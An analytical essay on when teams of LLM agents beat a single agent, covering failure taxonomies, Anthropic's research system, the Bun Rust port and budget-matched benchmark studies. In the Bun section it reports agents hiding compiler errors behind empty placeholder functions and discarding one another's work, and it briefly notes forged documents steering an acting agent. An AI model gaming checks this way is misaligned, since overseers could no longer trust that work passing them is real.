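*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways that teams of agents fail. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five systems and noted every kind of failure until they stopped finding new ones. Three annotators then labelled small batches separately and revised the definitions until they agreed closely, with a kappa score of 0.88 (0 is no more agreement than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o1 model then applied the definitions to all 1,642 traces from seven systems. In a test against human labels, o1 found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about 83% of the failures it reported matched the human labels.

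| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
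| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be percentages of failures rather than of runs. Other papers still repeat the group totals from an earlier version, which used just over 200 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%.

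A single agent can also make some of the mistakes in this table, such as repeating steps, missing the point at which it should stop or skipping a check. Cemri and colleagues did not label single agents on the same tasks, so their catalogue cannot show how many of these failures a single agent would have avoided. Only three of the modes are directly about communication between agents: not asking for clarification, ignoring input and withholding information. Together they account for less than 10% of the failures, but a handover like the one about the leases may leave no visible sign in a trace, so annotators could easily miss it.

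A label also doesn't establish why a run failed, since successful runs contained many of the same failures. In one comparison, disobeying the task was twice as common in MetaGPT's successful runs as in its failed ones, but not recognizing when to stop appeared almost only in failed runs. Cemri and colleagues also warn that different causes can look alike. If an agent lacks a fact, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored the message, or the software may have dropped part of the agent's history.

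Changing a system and running it again gives better evidence of cause. ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, completed 8 of 32 programming tasks in its original form. It completed 11 when the researchers clarified the agents' roles, and 13 when they instead made the team repeat its work until one agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment. These numbers are small, but they suggest that better design can prevent some failures without merging the agents into one. The catalogue may also not fit every kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of the catalogue's failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

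### One writer with readers, advisers and reviewers

Ten months after the first essay, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had found some multi-agent arrangements that worked. In most of them, only one agent, the writer, changes the product, while the others read, advise or review. This *single-writer design* still follows the principle about conflicting decisions, because the other agents' suggestions have no effect until the writer acts on them.

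Reading is the easiest part of a task to divide among agents. LangChain (2025), a company that makes software for building agents, explains that conflicting notes do less harm than conflicting pieces of code, which may be impossible to combine. Anthropic's research system likewise has several agents search and one write the report. In the acquisition example, several agents could search the 400 supply contracts while one agent decided what the findings meant for the price.

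An adviser is harder to use well. Cognition let a small, fast model consult a larger one when it was stuck, but the small model was poor at judging when it needed help and what to ask. Sending the adviser the small model's full context with a broad question such as "what should I do?" worked better, but Yan concedes that the first small model was not good enough to make the arrangement worthwhile. Pairing two strong models from different companies gave better results.

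Yan reports that Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin submits, and that about 58% of those bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. The figures come from Cognition, which sells both products. Yan doesn't say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms or how many bugs Devin Review missed.

According to Yan, review worked best when the reviewer had seen none of the writer's context. This seems to contradict the argument about lost information, which assumes a reader who makes perfect use of everything. In practice, models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows, and after hours of work a coding agent's context is full of abandoned ideas and old error messages. A new reviewer sees only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs. It also has to work out what the code does without knowing what the writer intended,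 so it may question something the writer took for granted, including an unsafe instruction from the user.

The writer still has to judge the reviewer's objections, because it has the user's request. Suppose a single agent gets the acquisition report right 72.9% of the time, and a reviewer leads it to correct half of the wrong reports. Accuracy rises to 86.5%. If false objections also lead the writer to spoil 5% of the reports that were right, accuracy rises only to 82.8%.

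Cognition has since moved beyond a single writer, and a manager agent can now divide a large job among several copies of Devin and combine their work. Yan reports that manager agents gave overly detailed instructions without knowing the code well, and that agents assumed the others could see what they saw. Copies did not share useful discoveries with each other unless Cognition had specifically designed them to. The 2025 essay described much the same problems, and Yan writes that the company is still working on them.

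### The limits of a single agent

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the history of a long job may not fit. In 2025, Yan proposed having another model compress the history into its key events and decisions, but acknowledged that this is hard to do well. Tran and Kiela's proof applies here too, because a compressed history is also a message made from the full history. An agent that works from summaries of its own past can lose the decision about the leases just as a team can, though it may have a better idea of what it will need later.

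Newer models can take in more text, which postpones the problem, but they don't necessarily use that text well. Tran and Kiela damaged the context that one model received and compared a single agent with the sequential team. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the team was clearly better. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. This suggests that dividing the work helps most when information is badly corrupted, though questions of this kind are a poor test of an agent that has been working for days.

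A single agent is also slow because it does one thing at a time, although dependent steps have to wait for each other anyway. Suppose the acquisition report takes an hour, of which 40 minutes is reading contracts. Four reading agents could cut the total to 30 minutes, but no number of readers could bring it below 20. Long histories also add computation, since the model processes its history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 60 steps processes about 1.8 million tokens of history, whereas three agents that take 20 steps each together process about 0.6 million. Software that stores and reuses earlier processing reduces the difference, and the teams that Gao and colleagues measured used far more tokens than shorter histories could have saved.

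An agent working alone has nobody to question its assumptions. The main remedy is a reviewer with a fresh context, but if the reviewer runs on the same model, it may have the same blind spots. Yan expects this to cause little trouble because models now receive high-quality training, but gives no measurements.

Finally, all the work depends on one agent's history. If the agent misreads the debt early on, every later step may build on the mistake, and if it reads a forged contract, it has the authority to act on what the forgery says. If a developer saves the agent's state regularly and someone notices the error, the agent can be restarted from before it happened. Using separate read-only agents for untrusted documents adds some protection. But the main agent still acts on their reports, so a false statement in a contract can reach it through an accurate summary.

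## The case for linking specialist agents

A main agent that sends other agents to read untrusted documents already depends on them. Designers who favor linked specialists think this kind of dependence makes a team more useful than its members would be separately. A valuation agent that can use a specialist's reading of the accounts doesn't have to be good at reading accounts itself. Five agents can search five places at once, and an agent that sees another's work can find mistakes in it. These designers still worry about errors and lost information, but they would deal with both by choosing carefully where agents depend on one another and what they pass to each other.

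### Anthropic's research system

The Research feature of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, answers questions by searching the web and the user's own files. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains that the feature has a lead agent, which coordinates a varying number of subagents.

When a user asks a question, the lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan outside its context, because the software cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each a part of the question. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, decides what to look for next and finally sends back a summary. The lead agent combines the summaries and decides whether it knows enough. If not, it revises the plan or creates more subagents. When it has enough, a citation agent searches the documents for passages that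 support the report's claims and adds the citations.

Within one round, the subagents work much like independent agents. From the second round on, they can build on one another's findings through the lead agent. For example, if one subagent finds a mention of a lawsuit in Brazil, the lead agent can send another to search Brazilian court records.

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't give either score, but its wording suggests that the figure is relative, so if the single agent scored 40%, the team would have scored 76%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the task among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at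 a time, and failed. This task suits a team unusually well because a subagent can look up one company's board without knowing another's.

The team also used far more text. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or almost four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

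These figures cast doubt on the idea that the links between agents make the team valuable, since the team may have won mainly by using more tokens. Anthropic writes that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. It argues for using a team because one agent soon reaches the limit of its context, while several agents with separate contexts can together read much more. Token use isn't the only factor, since moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

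Such work is hard to grade because a research report rarely has one right answer. Anthropic had a language model score reports on factual accuracy, citations, completeness, choice of sources and use of tools. Human testers still noticed that early agents preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers.

### Where to divide a task

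Anthropic considers teams of agents a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend on one another in many ways. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who studied organizations and human problem-solving, described in general terms the systems that do divide well and called them *nearly decomposable*.

His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms, and poor insulation between the cubicles within each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room soon settles at its own average, while the rooms take days to reach the same temperature. Suppose there are two rooms of two cubicles each, with each cubicle backing onto one in the other room, and heat flows 100 times as easily within a room as between rooms. By the time the temperature difference between a room's two cubicles has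 shrunk by 95%, the difference between the rooms' averages has shrunk by only 3%.

Simon concluded that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to track long-run temperature changes across the whole building.

In the acquisition report, the accounts agent reads hundreds of pages of filings and keeps revising its view of one page because of another. The valuation agent needs only a few totals from that work, so the two jobs are easy to separate. If the developer instead gave one agent the odd-numbered pages and another the even-numbered ones, each would constantly need something that only the other had read.

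Simon argued that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature and in human organizations, though very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. A developer therefore can't assume that a given task will be. The copy of Flappy Bird, for example, did not divide neatly into a bird and a background, because the visual style affected both.

Simon also used a parable to show why a system should have stable parts. Two watchmakers each build watches of 1,000 pieces, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. With a 1% chance of an interruption with each piece, Hora finishes about nine in ten of the units he starts, while Tempus finishes about 44 watches in every million attempts. Simon estimated that Tempus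 would need about 4,000 times as long per watch, though counting every piece each man expects to add, including repeats, gives about 2,000. For agents, a stable unit is a saved result that has passed a test. An agent that fails can restart from the last one.

Simon's theory suggests dividing a system where the resulting parts would have few connections between them. The computer scientist David Parnas considered what each part should hide from the others in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compared two designs for a program that produces an index. In the conventional design, each module carried out one step of the processing, and most modules relied on how the program stored the text. In his own design, each module hid a decision that might later change, such as the storage format, and other modules could reach the text only through a few fixed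 functions. Changing the storage format then required changes to one module instead of most of them.

This seems to conflict with Yan's principle that agents should share their full traces, since Parnas wants agents to share as little as possible about their work. The disagreement is about whether a designer can tell in advance which decisions matter to the other agents. The valuation agent doesn't need to be told which search tool the accounts agent used, but it does need to be told whether the debt includes leases.

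Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark later explained in *Design Rules* (2000) why separate modules are worth money. They treated each module as an option, because its owner can replace it with a better version but doesn't have to. Suppose a developer has new versions of all three agents in the acquisition example, each equally likely to raise or lower the system's accuracy by 2 points, and the effects add up. If the developer can test and replace the agents separately, the average gain is 1 point per agent, or 3 in total. If the developer has to accept or reject all three together, the average gain is only 1.5 points, because rejecting bad versions sometimes means rejecting good ones too. The advantage disappears if the new accounts agent works well alone but reports its figures in a way that the valuation agent misreads.

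### A format and a checkpoint

If the accounts and valuation agents share a live spreadsheet, the accounts agent may change the debt figure a dozen times as it reads. The valuation agent recalculates the price each time, even when the change is a mistake that the accounts agent soon corrects.

To loosen this coupling, the developer can have the accounts agent hand over one finished record with fixed fields, and add a checkpoint, a short program that tests the record before the valuation agent may read it.

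| Field | Entry | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | 135 million | Equals the sum of the items |
| Items | Bank loan 90 million, bonds 30 million, leases 15 million | Each amount appears on the page cited for it |
| Date of the figures | 31 December | Matches the starting date of the profit forecast |
| Leases counted as debt? | Yes | The profit forecast does not deduct them again |

The valuation agent now receives one debt figure instead of twelve. Whatever the format, the price still depends closely on the debt because of how buyers value companies. But drafts, changes of wording and corrected mistakes no longer reach the valuation agent. The developer can also move the accounts agent to another model without changing the valuation agent, as long as the new model fills in the same fields correctly.

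The last row of the table would have prevented the double counting of the leases, but the developer would include that row in the format only after foreseeing the problem or seeing it happen.

The tests also can't detect what is missing from the record. If the accounts agent overlooks a footnote in which the company guarantees another firm's loan of 20 million, the three items still add up to 135 million and every page reference is correct. Someone has to reread the filings to find the guarantee. A field that accepts only a number can hide the accounts agent's doubts, so it helps to include a space for unresolved questions, but the valuation agent then has to interpret free text, which carries the same risk of misunderstanding as an ordinary message.

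### Designing for interdependence

A fixed record suits exchanges that a designer can plan, but agents may also need help at moments nobody planned. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method for designing that help. It covers people working with robots, but the method extends naturally to two software agents. Johnson and colleagues thought engineers relied too much on dividing a job into tasks and assigning each to a person or a machine, which ignores the tasks that both have to do together.

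Johnson and colleagues distinguish *hard* interdependence, without which the work cannot go ahead, from *soft* interdependence, which is optional help such as a warning or a message that one is running late. In their experience, handling soft interdependence well often separates great teams from good ones. They set three requirements:

- *Observability*: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what it knows about the task.
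- *Predictability*: each party acts predictably enough for the other to rely on its actions when making plans.
- *Directability*: each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The aim is to provide enough of each without giving agents too much information. Anthropic's early agents, for example, distracted one another with excessive updates.

The designer fills in an interdependence analysis table to find out what a particular team needs. Each row covers one capacity that a task requires, such as a skill or a piece of knowledge. One column rates the performer's ability to do the task, and others rate how much each teammate could help.

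| Color | In the performer's column | In a teammate's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help for the task to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

One row of Johnson and colleagues' table describes a robot that has to judge whether it can drive over an obstacle. The robot is marked yellow because it sometimes misjudges, and the human operator is also marked yellow because a second opinion would make the judgment more reliable. If the designer chooses to support this help, three requirements follow. The operator has to see the obstacle (observability), the robot must reliably ask before it goes ahead (predictability), and the answer must change what the robot does (directability). The engineer who built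 the system met all three with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If the operator didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself.

The decision about leases would produce a similar row. The accounts agent can classify lease payments, but not reliably, and the valuation agent could help because it has information on how the forecast handles them. To do so, the valuation agent needs the list of items, notice that the accounts agent will raise doubtful ones before finishing, and a way to request a figure without the leases. The record in the previous example provides only the list. The other two require messages in both directions, which turns one-way dependence into interdependence.

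Johnson and colleagues applied their method in a contest for teams operating a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. The team first automated the task of picking up a hose by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. The operator could no longer check the grip, the robot could not check it either, and the replay kept failing. The team then let the operator preview each step, but any fault still meant stopping and recording a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team used 50 scripts during the five contest runs of the hose task. Half ran without intervention, and the team recovered from all eight that failed.

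The team won with 52 out of 60 points, to the runner-up's 39. A single contest isn't enough to separate the effect of the method from the skill of the team, which included the method's inventors. But the result shows that full automation wasn't necessary to win, even though the organizers had restricted bandwidth to encourage it.

### Translating Bun

In May 2026, a much larger group of agents translated Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had started it in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and crashes and memory leaks kept recurring. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. An unreleased early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work.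 Sumner works for the model's developer, Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that took tasks from a list, passed them to agents and had other agents review the results. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Other agents went through the program's data structures and recorded how long each piece of memory had to last, with two reviewers checking each proposal. These documents settled many decisions that separate agents might otherwise have made in conflicting ways. Baldwin and Clark used the term *design rules* for such decisions, which every module has to follow.

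After a trial on three files, the agents began on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they caught code that the compiler had accepted even though it released memory it had passed to another library while that library was still using it.

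Within about two minutes, agents sharing one copy of the program began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands and later split the agents across four copies, 16 to each.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents wrote the Rust code in about two days, but none of it worked yet. Much of the remaining time went into making the parts work together. When the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, the workflow sorted them by section of the program and divided them among the 64 agents. Some agents made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behavior stopped within a few hours.

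Bun's existing tests then checked all the agents' work together. Because the tests were in TypeScript, they could check the Rust version exactly as they had checked the Zig version. A full run made more than a million checks. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code after every test passed on all six platforms.

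One engineer could not read a million new lines in that time. Sumner read the workflows' output, looked for recurring problems and had Claude change the instructions that caused them, instead of correcting the code by hand. He also compared many files with the originals himself, and checked that the reviewers were catching differences and that the tests were not being skipped.

The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of the original program. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

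The port is strong evidence that many linked agents can write code at once, although in 2025 Anthropic had considered such teams a poor fit for most coding. But the task was unusually favorable. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, its division into files gave the agents separate pieces to work on, and few projects have such thorough tests. Nobody tried the same translation with a single agent, so the case doesn't show how much the team added beyond speed.

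The tests also missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation but not after it), all since fixed. In one, a line of Zig both checked a condition and updated a list of files. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from the finished product, so the update disappeared too. The version that developers use for testing still worked.

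Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found some independent support for this in July, when he searched a copy of Claude Code and found Bun 1.4.0, although the latest full release was still 1.3.14. This confirms that the new version was in real use, but gives little indication of how many faults remain.

### Cost and the coordinator

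The main objection to linked agents is their cost. Anthropic accepts that they make sense only for tasks valuable enough to justify the price of the extra tokens. It also found that agents were poor at judging how much effort a question deserved, and early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple one. Its prompts now instruct them to use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents only for complex research. Running subagents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%, and some users will gladly pay for that speed.

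Critics also say the coordinator can cause errors. Yan complained that subagents misunderstand their subtasks, and Anthropic had the same problem. When the lead agent gave a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then had the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. But clearer instructions can't correct a bad plan, and an error in the plan can affect every subagent.

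The lead agent can also slow the whole system down. In the 2025 design, it waited for every subagent in a round to finish and could not redirect any of them while they worked. If each of five subagents has an independent 10% chance of getting stuck on a slow search, the chance that at least one delays the round is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten subagents, it is 65%. Letting the lead agent act on each result as it arrives would reduce the waiting, but Anthropic warns that doing so makes results harder to combine and errors harder to contain. Anthropic expected better models to eventually make the change worthwhile.

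Johnson and colleagues explain that such problems multiply because the solution to one dependency creates another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to avoid obstacles also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, Anthropic's lead agent does the planning for its subagents, but all their findings then have to pass through it, and details may get lost. To prevent this, Anthropic lets subagents save long results, such as code or reports, in an outside store and send the lead agent only a reference. This preserves the details, but it also creates a shared store like the one in the Tampere experiment unless the developer controls who can read each file.

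## Which design does better on the same budget?

Anthropic's team of research agents may have beaten a single agent mainly by using more tokens. To separate the effects of a team's organization and its extra tokens, an experimenter has to give every design the same budget.

Kim and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. The revised 2026 version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five designs: a single agent, independent agents, a centralized team, a decentralized team and a hybrid. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams had three agents, plus a coordinator in the centralized design. Every design had the same tools and task instructions.

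### Results by task

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each design completed, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark (number of tasks) | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, questions for a junior analyst (50) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| WorkBench, office tasks (100) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research (100) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
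| PlanCraft, crafting items in Minecraft (100) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software (20) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks (20) | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |

On finance, the centralized team completed 80.8% more tasks than the single agent. On crafting, every team did worse than the single agent, from 39% worse for the hybrid to 70% worse for the independent agents. The decentralized team's 9.2% gain on web research is a difference of only 2.9 percentage points, which may be partly due to chance.

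The agents' traces suggest why finance and crafting differ so much. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the item. In a centralized team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because the third agent could look up the recipe and see the inventory itself. Dividing the crafting steps would not have helped either, since each step changes the inventory that the next one starts from.

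In a finance task, a single agent searched one source after another. In the team, one agent covered the news, a second the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. Each of the three could search without the others' results, so the task was nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

The crafting result favors keeping dependent work inside one agent. The finance result favors linked specialists, but less strongly than the 80.8% gain suggests. Independent agents, which exchanged nothing, completed about 55% of the finance tasks, 20 points more than the single agent. The centralized team beat the single agent by 28 points, so most of its gain seems to have come from dividing the reading rather than from communication.

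### What the teams spent

| Design | Average success | Turns per task | Extra turns | Failures relative to a single agent | Reported "error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

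A turn is one exchange in which an agent reasons and responds. Kim and colleagues present these averages as covering all six benchmarks, but the figures for single, independent and centralized agents match the average of only the first four benchmarks in the previous table. If all six count equally, the averages are about 46% for single agents, 38% for independent ones, 46% for decentralized teams and 44% for centralized ones. Either way, the decentralized team scores at most about one percentage point higher than the single agent and takes more than three times as many turns.

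Kim and colleagues gave each design the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. A single agent then has about 670 tokens per turn, and a centralized team has about 170. They estimate that a team of ten agents would need about 157 turns, leaving about 30 tokens per turn. They conclude that teams of more than three or four agents have too few tokens per turn to reason well. But this limit comes from the small budget, and a team with millions of tokens would not face it.

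The budgets were also less equal than they sound. According to an appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a decentralized team could take 27 (three agents taking three steps in each of three rounds). Centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only about a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens in total.

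Some results are still useful when budgets are unequal, and *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a simple rule for interpreting them. If a team loses to separate or single agents that used no more resources than it did, a larger team budget cannot explain the loss. If a team wins, the result counts in its favor only when the other side had at least as large a budget. By this rule, the teams' losses on crafting remain valid, but part of their gain on finance may have come from doing more work.

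### Do independent agents multiply errors?

In a January 2026 post for Google Research, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent agents "amplified errors by 17.2x", while a coordinator held the figure to 4.4. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.18 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Others have often repeated the 17.2 figure as if separate agents failed 17 times as often, which would mean an impossible failure rate of 918%. Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents, despite their supposed amplification of 4.4.

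The revised paper calls the 17.2 a *trace-level* figure. It comes from analyzing the tokens in the agents' records, and is better read as an estimate of extra work than as a count of wrong results. Kim and colleagues gave each design a single value and used it for every benchmark.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how much each factor contributes to success. Error amplification had no detectable effect of its own (p = 0.66; values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of an effect). It had a small effect in combination with the single agent's success rate, but they conclude that efficiency and overhead better explain the differences between designs.

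The independent agents' mistakes went straight into the final result because the last step joined their outputs without a vote or a cross-check. The Google post attributes the 17.2 figure to errors that "cascaded unchecked", but agents that never see one another's outputs can't pass errors to one another. The study doesn't test voting among separate agents, which is the method MAKER used, so its results for independent agents are weak evidence against that method.

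The evidence that linked agents catch some errors is better. Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors, and teams with a coordinator or a debate made 22.7% fewer on average than single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, on finance, where other agents could check the numbers. But extra links also led to coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrids.

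### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also offer the rule that a team helps only when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks. A strong single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, but the team's messages still use part of the budget.

The number comes from two terms in the regression. Let *P* be the single agent's success rate and *A* the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The part of predicted success that depends on the two terms is

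(0.040 − 0.236*P*) × *A*.

Adding agents raises the prediction as long as *P* is below 0.040/0.236 = 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a success rate of about 45%.

They tested the rule on the two software benchmarks, using the best of the four team designs for each model, and report that in 15 of 16 cases it correctly predicted whether the team would do better or worse than the model alone. It was right that GPT-5 nano would improve, from 5% of the SWE-bench tasks alone to 35% in its best team, and that Claude Sonnet 4 would do worse, falling from 70% to 55%. The exception was GPT-5, which solved 65% alone and 70% in a decentralized team.

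This record makes the rule look more accurate than it is, because each score came from only 20 tasks. Suppose all five designs would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run. A single agent that happened to solve only 6 of the 20 would almost certainly score below the best of four teams. One that solved 12 would match or beat all four about 79% of the time (assuming independent results). Luck alone would then make teams appear to help weak agents and harm strong ones. Luck can't explain the whole pattern, though, since single agents' scores ranged from 5% to 80%.

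The threshold is also uncertain. The 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying only this number across that interval moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 is uncertain too, because results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, which makes 260 configurations on six benchmarks much weaker evidence than 260 unrelated experiments. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of that term rose from 0.004 to 0.105.

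They nevertheless call saturation their most robust finding, citing a p-value of 0.004 that survives the same correction. But that p-value is for a different term, the single agent's success rate alone. It shows that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too, which is not evidence that teams stop helping at 45%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes a simple model in which such a threshold does arise, though not at any fixed level. Suppose each round of discussion leads 20% of the wrong agents to the right answer and 10% of the right agents to a wrong one. If a fraction *p* of the agents is right, the change in one round is

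0.2(1 − *p*) − 0.1*p*.

This is positive when *p* is below two thirds and negative when it is above, so discussion helps agents that are right 50% of the time and harms agents that are right 80% of the time. If the two rates are swapped, the threshold is one third. A designer would have to measure how often a particular team corrects and misleads its members on a particular task, instead of relying on the 45% figure.

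The form of the task can also matter more than the single agent's score. Under the rule, the buyer should leave the acquisition report to one agent because a single agent gets it right 72.9% of the time, even though the 400 supply contracts divide easily among several readers. On Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged only 34%, yet centralized teams did 19% worse.

### How well can the best design be predicted?

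Kim and colleagues report that their full equation picks the best design for 87% of the configurations left out when fitting it. Picking at random among five designs would be right 20% of the time, and a model based only on capability was right 54% of the time. But the left-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest. If several models in the fitting data did best in centralized teams on the finance benchmark, the equation has a good chance of being right about another model on that benchmark.

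The equation is much worse at predicting how often a design will succeed. In the same kind of test, its R-squared was 0.373, so it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates. A simpler equation that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measurements of overhead, messages, redundancy and error amplification added very little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success on a benchmark the equation has never seen is still difficult.

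The first version, from December 2025, made stronger claims. It covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and gave an R-squared of 0.513, and 0.89 for predictions about a benchmark that had been left out. The revision added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, along with the statistical corrections. The estimated penalty for adding agents to a strong single agent fell from 0.408 to 0.236, and the penalty for inefficient teams on tasks with many tools fell from 0.330 to 0.096. The 87% is the same in both versions, so anyone who cites it should check which version the accompanying figures come from.

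Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on three newer models, using web research.

| Model | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The equation gave the hybrid the highest predicted score, 56%, for all three models and was wrong each time. The simpler 45% rule did better: both Gemini models started below the threshold and gained a lot from the best team, while GPT-5.2 started at the threshold and gained little. These results favor linked agents for web research. They also count against any general claim that independent agents do worse than a single agent, because both Gemini models did slightly better with independent agents, even without a vote.

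All the teams described so far consisted of copies of one model. In a smaller test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. A weak model did less harm as coordinator than as a research agent. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 coordinating Sonnet 4.5 agents, the team scored 42%, compared with 37% the other way around. The differences are small, but they suggest that a developer who can't afford a strong model in every position should spend on the research agents first.

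### Newer tests

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) is the clearest test of the 45% rule in a new setting. It uses a customer-service benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records for an airline, a shop or a phone company. The multi-agent team had a coordinator that spoke to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and a policy adviser. Yang and Shi tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in about 7,950 conversations, and published their plan before starting.

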